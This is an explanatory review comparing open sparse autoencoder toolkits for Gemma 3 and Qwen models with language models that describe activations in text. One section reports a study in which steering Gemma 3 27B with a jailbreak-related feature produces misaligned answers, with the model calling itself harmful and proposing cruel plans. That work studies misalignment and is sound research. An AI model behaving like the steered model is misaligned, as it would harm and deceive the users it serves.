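# Open sparse autoencoder toolkits for language models, compared with tools that describe activations in text

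## Activations, features and the two ways of reading them

A language model converts text into numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and converts the result back into text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers, called activations, represent. Developers have published two kinds of tool for doing this with models whose weights anyone can download. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations down into a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and a person or a second model gives each entry a short label. A text reader is a language model trained to take activations as input and describe them, or answer questions about them, in ordinary prose. The two kinds of tool fail in different ways and need different checks.

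### Activations and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes an activation for each token. An activation is a vector, often thousands of numbers long.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer does this in two steps. An attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens, then an MLP sublayer, a small network that works on one token at a time, processes the result. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, which is why so many interpretability tools read from it. When they replaced activations in Google's Gemma 2 models with SAE reconstructions, errors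 in the residual stream hurt the model's predictions more than errors of similar relative size in one sublayer's output, probably because that output is only a small part of the stream.

Reading an activation one number at a time reveals little. Researchers call the individual numbers inside an MLP sublayer neurons, and some neurons track one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream is even harder to read this way, because there is no reason for any single coordinate to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could scramble the coordinates of this type of vector with an invertible linear map, undo the map in the weights that follow,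 and have an identical model.

### Superposition

The alternative is to look for directions. In the view Elhage and colleagues describe, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the distance along that direction is the concept's strength, and an activation with several concepts present is the sum of their vectors. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but if they can overlap slightly, the number it can hold grows exponentially with n. Superposition means that a network uses this extra room to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap.

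Overlap causes interference, in which one active concept looks like weak activity of its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to find out when overlap is worth the interference. One was trained to compress five inputs into two dimensions and recover them. With all five inputs usually non-zero, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each input is zero four times out of five), it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so an input at strength 1 shows up at about 0.31 on each neighbour. A nonlinear step that sets small values to zero can remove this interference, as long as few inputs are active at once.

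These were toy networks on synthetic data, and the researchers who built them thought it very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory since then, treats recovery as the practical problem, because a concept stored in superposition is useful only to the extent that something can recover its value despite the interference. An SAE is an attempt to recover those values from outside the model.

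### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Researchers run the language model over billions of tokens of text, collect the activations, and train the SAE to output whatever it received as input while using only a few hidden units each time. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write its two halves, an encoder and a decoder, as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

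x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers, and f(x) is a much longer list of M numbers. The function σ sets nearly all the entries of f(x) to zero, and the b terms are constant offsets. Each column of the matrix W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of f(x) sets how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction x̂. Together the columns form the dictionary, whose width M ranges from about 16,000 to a million in Gemma Scope 2.

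A feature is one of these learned directions (the Gemma papers say "latent"). A concept is the property that researchers take the feature to stand for. It is worth keeping the two words apart, because nothing in the training guarantees that they match. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in f(x). This penalty is easy to optimise, but it pulls every active entry towards zero, not only the unwanted ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty and uses a σ that keeps only the k largest entries. The Gemma dictionaries use JumpReLU, which zeroes every entry below a learned threshold,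 and are trained with a penalty directly on the number of non-zero entries, called L0. Papers usually report L0 as an average over many tokens.

A two-dimensional example shows the tradeoff between error and sparsity. The vector to reconstruct is x = (3, 3.2), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.707, 0.707). The diagonal alone, at strength 4.38, gives (3.1, 3.1), with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and an L0 of 1. The other two directions, at strengths 3 and 3.2, reconstruct x exactly, but L0 is 2. If the loss adds λ for each active feature to the squared error, it is 0.02 + λ for the diagonal and 2λ for the other two directions, so the diagonal has the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.02.

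Even if the model computed the two coordinates separately, one for "French" and one for "contract", the SAE would still do better with a single "French contract" feature if French contracts were common in the training text. The loss measures how well a dictionary can reconstruct activations using few active features, and the features that do this best need not be the ones the model uses. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly because it would have a direction for each one, but would reveal no structure.

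Raw squared error is hard to compare across layers, since activations in some layers are far larger than in others. The usual remedy is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the activations in the toy case lay at an average squared distance of 2 from their mean, an average error of 0.02 would give an FVE of 0.99. Some papers, Lieberum and colleagues among them, report the fraction unexplained instead, which is 1 minus the FVE.

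### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

The October 2023 demonstration by Bricken and colleagues used about the smallest language model that still had the problem, with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They collected 8 billion activations, trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable, and more so than the neurons. They stayed agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

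Eight months later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, reading the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. Reaching that size depended partly on preventing features from going inactive. In large dictionaries, up to 90% of features stop firing altogether during training if nobody intervenes, and the group reduced that share to 7%. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

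To check quality, they ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation and measured how much worse its predictions became. The result depends heavily on the scale used. On a common one, where 0% is the damage from setting the activation to zero and 100% is no damage, the SAE scored 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale. By another measure, GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation, so the SAE clearly left out information that mattered to the model.

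### How features get their labels

Training a sparse autoencoder produces feature directions but doesn't label them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that the loss would be just as low if no human could understand any of the features, so someone has to interpret each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it and looking for what they have in common.

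When there are millions of features, a language model writes the explanations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed the procedure for neurons. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron fired, wrote an explanation, and then predicted from the explanation alone how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. A little over 1,000 scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly.

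Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version for SAEs. Their labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a short description. In a test called detection, a scoring model then receives the description and a mixture of passages, and has to pick out the ones on which the feature fires. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer has to determine whether the feature fires on those tokens. Both tests need passages without the feature, because a typical feature fires in fewer than one context in 10,000 and a label that cannot rule out the rest has little value.

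Checking a label costs far more than writing one. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $20 per 100,000 features, while detection with the same Llama model costs $588, roughly thirty times as much. Predicting firing strengths, as Bills and colleagues did, costs at least $3,600 for the same number. The cheaper tests do not seem much worse. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings of how well labels fitted the texts, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for the older method.

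Labels can still be too narrow or too broad. If the labelling model is given only the strongest activations, its label tends to be specific and miss the weaker ones, whereas a sample across the whole range can produce a label too vague to use. Over-broad labels can also score well. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" scored highly because the test hardly penalised false positives. They expected the problem to grow as dictionaries became larger and features more specific.

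Some features are harder to label because they have more to do with what the model is about to write than with what it has read. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The label based on its input texts got a detection score of only 0.6, where guessing would get about 0.5. Switching the feature on makes its effect easy to see in the output, so they proposed scoring labels on that effect as well. On average, features with poor input-based labels did slightly better on this second test. A low detection score may therefore mean that the label was based on the input when the feature's meaning was clearer from the output. A high score may reflect only a correlation that fails on unfamiliar text, as OpenAI cautioned about its neuron explanations.

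### Having a language model read the vector

The other approach replaces the dictionary with a text reader, a model that receives the activation as part of its input, along with an ordinary prompt, and writes about it in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question a user asks about an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to write a free description and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone. They score the pair by FVE, as one would an SAE, but first scale every activation to length 1 so that differences in length don't affect the score. Neither kind of reader is limited to a fixed list of features or needs a separate labelling step. An SAE label can be wrong, but it stays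 attached to one feature, so anyone can test it on thousands of passages. A text reader writes new sentences for every activation, and some of them are confabulations, false statements that look like all the others.

### Open-weight and closed models

Both approaches need a model's activations, which only someone who can run its weights can get. Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 are open-weight families, so anyone can download the models, run them and record their activations at every layer. The public toolkits cover families like these, usually some time after release, because a dictionary for a finished model must be trained on that model's activations.

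Developers of closed frontier models such as Claude and the later GPT models sell access to the output but keep the weights, and they study the models with their own tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes using the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but the trained readers that the company published are for open models. Similarly, in 2024 OpenAI put up a website where visitors could browse GPT-4's features, but the dictionaries it released for download were for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The GPT-4 dictionary would have been of limited use to outsiders anyway, because they had no GPT-4 activations to apply its directions to.

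Lieberum and colleagues complained that research on proprietary models was hard for others to build on, so Google DeepMind trained the first Gemma Scope. It included more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer and sublayer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

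## Gemma Scope 2 and its tools for every layer of Gemma 3

The first Gemma Scope had over 2,000 SAEs, counting every sparsity setting, but it covered only three layers of the largest Gemma 2 model, which has 27 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues trained almost all of the SAEs on pretrained models, which continue whatever text they receive. The only chat model they trained SAEs on was the 9-billion-parameter one, again at three layers, so the largest chat model had none.

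Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. Its interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had already made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The suite has tools for every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models, which come in five sizes (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B), each with a pretrained and a chat version. The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone use and modify the suite's weights as long as they give credit.

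McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to make Gemma Scope 2. The first release needed about 20 pebibytes (some 22 petabytes), mostly because activations take up far more room than the text that produces them. The 8 billion activations from a single site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues still kept the activations on disk because running the model again would typically have cost at least ten times as much as storing them for up to 100 days.

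InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) opens by mistakenly describing the suite as a way to interpret Gemini 3, a closed model family. The tools work only on Gemma 3, which the article names correctly further down.

### What each layer has

Every layer has SAEs for three sites: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP sublayer, and the residual stream after the MLP has added to it. Each site has SAEs of two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and each width has one SAE with a target L0 of 10 and one with a target of 100. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so it has 744 SAEs for the pretrained version and 744 for the chat version.

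Four layers of each model have a larger selection, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the network (layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model). At these layers, the widths also include 65,000 and, for the residual stream only, a million, and the target L0 is 10, 50 or 150. For most purposes, the developers recommend residual-stream SAEs with 262,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60. The all-layer sets have target L0s of only 10 and 100, so this recommendation can be followed only at the four selected layers.

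The deepest of the four layers may be of little use for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change its output. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that Gemma 3 4B adopts in chat, uses layers 9, 17 and 22 but not 29. In preliminary tests, steering at layer 29 had little effect on the output, presumably because only five layers remained to act on the change.

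### How the dictionaries were trained

JumpReLU, the σ in these SAEs, has a separate threshold θ for every feature. With z for the value the encoder computes for a feature,

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

If θ is 0.5, a value of 0.4 becomes 0, while 0.9 stays 0.9. The number of active features can vary from token to token, unlike in an SAE that always keeps the k largest values. Learning θ is difficult because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The developers use a smoothed estimate of the gradient instead.

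In the first Gemma Scope, the penalty was λ times the number of active features. The developers tried different values of λ and measured what L0 came out. McDougall and colleagues instead chose the L0 they wanted, written here as L*, and penalised departures from it:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (2 / L*) × (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of features active on the token. Suppose L* is 50. With 60 active features the penalty is 0.04 × 10² = 4 times λ, and with 40 it is also 4 times λ, so the loss discourages using too few features as well as too many. At 100 active features it reaches 100 times λ, exactly what the older penalty would charge. The older one would still charge 40 times λ at 40 features and go on pushing the count down.

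An average of 50 active features per token could include a few that fire on nearly every token, so the developers added a smaller penalty on features that fire very often. JumpReLU makes this fairly easy, because the smoothed estimate used for the number of active features on one token can also be used for how often one feature fires across a batch of tokens.

Gemma Scope 2 also used a version of Matryoshka training, which is meant to reduce a fault called feature absorption. For example, once a dictionary has the "French contract" feature from the previous section, the general "French" feature can stay inactive on French contracts without harming the reconstruction, and the SAE needs one fewer active feature. A researcher who relies on the "French" feature to find French text will then miss the contracts.

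Matryoshka training nests small dictionaries inside a large one. The first few thousand features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the full width. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains such dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, with groups of 4,096 features, 16,384 features and the full width. If the smallest group has a "French" feature but no "French contract" feature, the "French" feature has to fire on French contracts too, because no other feature in that group can represent that the text is French.

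In Gemma 3 1B, features at the front of the dictionary fire more often than later ones, as one would expect if they were more general. It is less clear how far the technique solves the problem. According to DeepMind's release post, it resolves certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope, but the technical paper still lists as an open question whether it helps with feature splitting, where a broad feature in a small dictionary breaks into several narrow features in a larger dictionary.

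For the chat models, the developers started from the SAEs of the pretrained versions and trained them further. They took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, had the matching Gemma model answer them, and trained on the activations from those conversations. Earlier work at DeepMind had found that most features carry over from a pretrained model to its chat version. Starting from the same dictionary also lets researchers compare the two models directly by looking for features that changed during the further training.

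A few SAEs went through another round intended to make their features matter more to the model's predictions. The training objective for it was

(MSE + αβ × KL) / (1 + β)

MSE is the reconstruction error. KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. α rescales KL to the size of MSE, so β alone sets the weight of the KL term.

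### Transcoders and tools that span layers

An SAE can show which features are present at a layer, but it leaves open how the model computed them. A transcoder is better suited to that question. It receives the input to an MLP sublayer and has to predict the sublayer's output through a sparse list of features:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training minimises the squared distance between the transcoder's output ŷ and the MLP's actual output. The transcoder can then replace the MLP, with readable features instead of neurons. If one also holds the attention pattern fixed, one can calculate the direct influence of an earlier transcoder feature on a later one by simple multiplication.

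The suite has a second version of each transcoder with a skip connection, an extra term W_skip x that passes a linear transformation of the input straight to the output. Part of what an MLP does is linear, so the skip connection can handle that part and leave the sparse features to account for the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that the skip connection lowered error at the same L0, and they call it strictly beneficial in their announcement.

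Single-layer tools of either type have trouble with concepts that persist or build up over several layers. Separate dictionaries may each contain a copy of the same concept, or each capture only part of it. A crosscoder learns one shared dictionary for several layers. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover the residual stream at the four selected depths. Each feature reads from one of those layers and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones. The developers call this "weakly causal", meaning that a feature can't use information from a later layer to reconstruct an earlier one. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to every MLP in the model. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

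| Tool | Reads | Predicts | Gemma 3 sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | One site in one layer | The same activation | All, every layer |
| Transcoder, with or without skip connection | Input to one MLP | Output of that MLP | All, every layer |
| Crosscoder | Residual stream at four layers | Residual stream at the same four layers | All |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Inputs to all MLPs | Outputs of all MLPs | 270M and 1B |

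CLTs are hard to scale to the larger models because they need a separate set of decoder weights for every combination of a layer they read from and a layer they write to. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so a CLT for it would need 1,953 sets of decoder weights, compared with 62 for ordinary transcoders. The developers wrote code that computes only with the active features, which kept computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers.

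To save training time, Gemma Scope 2 built its multi-layer tools from trained single-layer ones. Joining the dictionaries gave many near-duplicates, because a concept that persists for ten layers has a feature in all ten. Gemma Scope 2 therefore picked features starting from the earliest layer and, for each one, removed its closest match in every later layer. At the end of training, the features were still fairly close to their starting points.

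### Attribution graphs and the Dallas example

Transcoders are mainly used to draw attribution graphs, which estimate which features caused other features, and ultimately the output, for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

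The first step is to train a CLT, which for Haiku had 30 million features, and replace the MLP outputs with its predictions. The resulting replacement model is a rough copy of the original. With the largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

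To remove the discrepancy for the prompt under study, the researchers then add an error term wherever the CLT's prediction was off, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The adjusted copy gives exactly the original's output on this prompt. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but they show how much of the computation the features fail to explain.

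The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The strength of the connection from a source to a target is

connection = activation of the source × weight from source to target

If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the connection would be 3. The sum of all the connections into "say Austin" is its value before the threshold. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a pruning step keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes remain, and people group related ones by hand.

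Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In the graph, "Dallas" features led to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "say Austin". The graph also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and both paths seemed to contribute.

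The graph describes the replacement model, and Haiku itself might work differently, so the researchers tested Haiku by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin", barely affected "say a capital", and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku answer with something that was not a capital. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

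The swap is strong evidence because the graph predicts a specific wrong answer, and the original model could easily have given a different one. Šekrst and Geld, who use the Dallas case as their benchmark for a good explanation, caution that the features the researchers manipulated still belong to the transcoder, so the test reduces the dependence on a substitute model but doesn't remove it.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they described their case studies as successes that captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can trace information that moved from one token to another but can't explain why the model moved it.

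Outsiders can now do the same kind of analysis on Gemma 3 with the open library *circuit-tracer*, which computes the graphs and lets users set features to chosen values to test them. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) announced a version that supports Gemma 3. The three larger sizes have no CLT, so users have to work with one transcoder per layer. Ameisen and colleagues think single-layer transcoders still give useful results, but the graphs are more cluttered because a concept that lasts through many layers appears as a chain of features.

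Computing a graph takes much less time than interpreting and testing it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used single-layer transcoders on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, reports run times from a few seconds for the 0.6B model to a minute or two for the 14B, with each graph limited to the 7,500 most influential features. The Gemma team recommends transcoders with 16,000 features for this work on large models, because the computing resources required rise steeply with width.

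### The developers' own tests

McDougall and colleagues warned in publishing their evaluations that researchers have not agreed on what makes a good SAE. Most of the detailed results are for Gemma 3 1B, and the test text came from the same distribution as the pretraining data unless they noted otherwise. There is therefore less published evidence for the 27B chat model, which many users will care about most, than for the 1B model.

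Reconstruction improved with higher L0 and with wider dictionaries. The paper plots this as curves, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports figures for the first Gemma Scope, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, that suggest the size of the effect. An SAE with 16,000 features and an L0 of 42 left 24.5% of the variance unexplained (an FVE of about 0.76). Nearly doubling the L0, to 81.5, reduced the unexplained share to 20.6%. Quadrupling the width reduced it to 21.3%, even with a slightly lower L0 of 38.

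In the 1B model, neither L0 nor width had much effect on how interpretable the features were. The measure of interpretability was an automated test much like detection, described in the previous section, so over-broad explanations may have scored well here too.

Rarer features scored slightly better than common ones, which gives some support to the frequency penalty. An aggressive form of the penalty removed every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens in the residual-stream SAEs, measured across 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. But if the model represents a property that holds for most tokens, such as the text being in English, an SAE without common features may have to spread it over several rarer ones or leave it out.

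Gemma Scope 2 compares transcoders by drawing attribution graphs for Gemma 3 1B on prompts such as "The National Data Authority (N", where the model has to complete the acronym. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needed fewer features than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the output, and skip connections reduced the number for both. Anthropic had found the same advantage for CLTs on its own models. The lack of CLTs for the 4B, 12B and 27B models is the clearest limitation for people who study them.

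### Safety features in the public demo

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, hosts the public demo by McDougall and colleagues. The demo runs on the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, a model that also has a public natural language autoencoder. Visitors can browse features related to safety and alignment, trace circuits on example prompts, or enter their own text to see which features respond. By late January 2026, Neuronpedia covered more than 64 million features from the ten Gemma 3 models, though some labels were still missing.

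DeepMind's release post describes a feature that responds to online scams and fraudulent emails. It fires on "Nigerian Prince", "defrauding", "spot a scam" and "discounted", so it is hard to tell whether it represents deception or the whole subject of scams. A monitor that flagged every activation would flag advice on avoiding scams as well as the scams themselves.

Neuronpedia's labels give limited help with such distinctions. The site labels a layer-53 feature "safety guidelines" and a layer-31 feature "security considerations and risks". Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model wrote both labels, and the second feature's page had no score for how well its label fits. Users can at least judge a label by reading the examples on the feature's page, which come from 238,145 chat prompts in the same two collections that the developers used to tune the SAEs.

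The release post also illustrates steering with a set of "pirate" features. When asked about its favourite activity, the model normally answers that it has no feelings or preferences, but with these features switched on, it says it enjoys plundering for treasure. Steering has since produced a more serious result on the 27B model.

### Steering Gemma 3 27B into misalignment

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned four open models, including Gemma 3 27B, on 5,400 subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on harmless answers from the same field.

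They ran both copies on 44 prompts likely to bring out bad behaviour and calculated how much more strongly each SAE feature fired, on average, in the misaligned copy. For Gemma 3 27B, they used the Gemma Scope 2 dictionary at layer 31 with 262,000 features and an L0 of 50, and another at layer 40. Most of the features with the largest shifts had to do with things like prompt structure. From the rest, they chose around 30 per model whose labels suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or refusal.

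The researchers tested each feature by adding its direction to the harmless copy and asking that copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, graded the 240 answers for alignment and coherence. The researchers considered only steering strengths at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, so that gibberish would not count.

Steering with feature 16410 at layer 31 made 62.08% of the answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on harmful answers had reached at most 35% in any model or field. The feature normally fires when a user tries to talk the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. The steered model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that they were hypothetical.

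Adding any large vector can disrupt a model, so Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 random features from the same pool of 200. The random features' best coherent results averaged between 0.06% and 0.20% misaligned answers, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. These averages cover the three smaller models, not Gemma 3 27B, but 62% is too far above them for general disruption to explain.

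It is less clear that the feature explains what fine-tuning does. Raising a feature that detects requests for an evil assistant may have the same effect as making such a request. Only a fifth of the selected features induced misalignment, and their ranking by how much they shifted in fine-tuning did not predict which ones would. Subtracting another Gemma 3 feature, number 6370, from the misaligned copies was more informative. It strongly reduced their bad answers in all three fields, so that feature's direction plays some part in the behaviour that training produced.

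*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces the features that Qwen3 models use to write, read and manage an agent's stored memories, and repeats this on the chat versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B with Gemma Scope 2 transcoders. It measures a "causal gap", with random ablations in the same layers as a control. In the 1B model, the gap was 0.27 for managing memories but only 0.06 for writing and 0.05 for reading. In the 4B model, the gaps for writing and reading rose to 0.29 and 0.33. The circuits became detectable in the same order as in Qwen3, which would have been difficult to check without ready-made transcoders for a second family of models.

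## Qwen-Scope and its use in model development

About four months after Gemma Scope 2, Alibaba released a set of SAEs for its own models. In the accompanying paper, *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) argue that researchers mostly use SAEs to inspect finished models, and that developers could use the same features while still building one. Most of the paper is therefore about applications, including steering, choosing benchmarks, preparing data and further training. It gives much less detail about the SAEs themselves.

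### What Alibaba released

The release has 14 sets of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with one SAE per layer in each set and 544 in all. The SAEs cover only the residual stream, and the release includes no transcoders, so Qwen-Scope alone is not enough to draw the attribution graphs described in the previous section.

| Model | Type | Layers | Features per SAE | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
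| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense, pretrained | 28 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dense, pretrained | 36 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Dense, pretrained | 24 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense, pretrained | 32 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense, chat | 64 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts, pretrained | 48 | 32,768 / 131,072 | 50 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts, pretrained | 40 | 32,768 / 131,072 | 50 / 100 |

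Alibaba Cloud says the training text was 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' own pretraining data. For comparison, the first Gemma Scope stored 8 billion activations for a single site in one layer. Qwen's pretraining data is private, so outsiders can't repeat the training.

Each downloadable file has an encoder matrix, a decoder matrix and two lists of offsets, but no feature labels. Users can load the SAEs through SAELens, an open library. Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base* shows the library's coverage of the 30B model. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page lets visitors browse features only from layer 11 of Qwen3.5-2B, and they can't enter their own text to see which features activate.

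### The top-k rule

All of the SAEs keep only the k largest feature values on each token. Gao and colleagues used this top-k rule for GPT-4, while Gemma Scope 2 uses learned thresholds.

Suppose a dictionary has four features, with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 on one token. Top-k with k = 2 keeps the 0.9 and the 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 on every feature also keeps the 0.7. If the values on the next token are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, top-k keeps the 0.3 and the 0.2, while the threshold keeps none.

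One drawback of fixing the number of features per token is that a comma gets as many as a technical term. Whether a feature fires also depends on how strong the other features are, so a value that is high enough on one token may be too low on another. This matters for several of the uses below, which count only whether a feature fired.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The "A3B" in Qwen3-30B-A3B means that only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active on any one token. The SAE reads the residual stream after the chosen experts have added their outputs, so the Qwen team could use the same training procedure as for ordinary (dense) models. But users can't tell from a feature which expert produced it, and the release has no tools for studying the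 router or individual experts.

The main change for the two mixture-of-experts models is a wider dictionary. Both have a residual stream of only 2,048 numbers, no longer than the 1.7B model's. The team's usual dictionary, 16 times the length of the stream, has 32,768 features, so they added one 64 times the length to capture finer distinctions. The narrow dictionaries come only with k = 50 and the wide ones only with k = 100, so it is hard to tell what the extra width contributes.

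The wide dictionaries are large downloads. The dimensions in Qwen's model card imply that the dictionaries for the 48 layers of the 30B model have about 26 billion weights in total, nearly as many as the model itself. For the dense 27B model, Qwen's dimensions imply 54 billion, twice as many as the model has.

### What the licence allows

Qwen-Scope's model cards list its licence as "other", with the name "qwen", rather than a standard open licence like Gemma Scope 2's. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* classes the general Qwen licence of September 2024 as "Proprietary Free", a category for software that costs nothing but is still subject to the owner's terms.

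The paper and the model cards also prohibit using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" and producing harmful content, including anything that violates "socialist core values". Violators lose their authorisation automatically, and the project owner reserves the right of final interpretation. Scientific research is clearly allowed. A company that wanted to steer a Qwen model in a commercial product would have reason to ask permission first, since steering arguably interferes with the model's capabilities.

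### How well the SAEs reconstruct activations

Deng and colleagues report that nearly all the SAEs finished training with a negligible number of dead features. In describing the training, they give no reconstruction error, no measure of how much the model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, and no interpretability scores. Google DeepMind published reconstruction and interpretability results for Gemma Scope 2.

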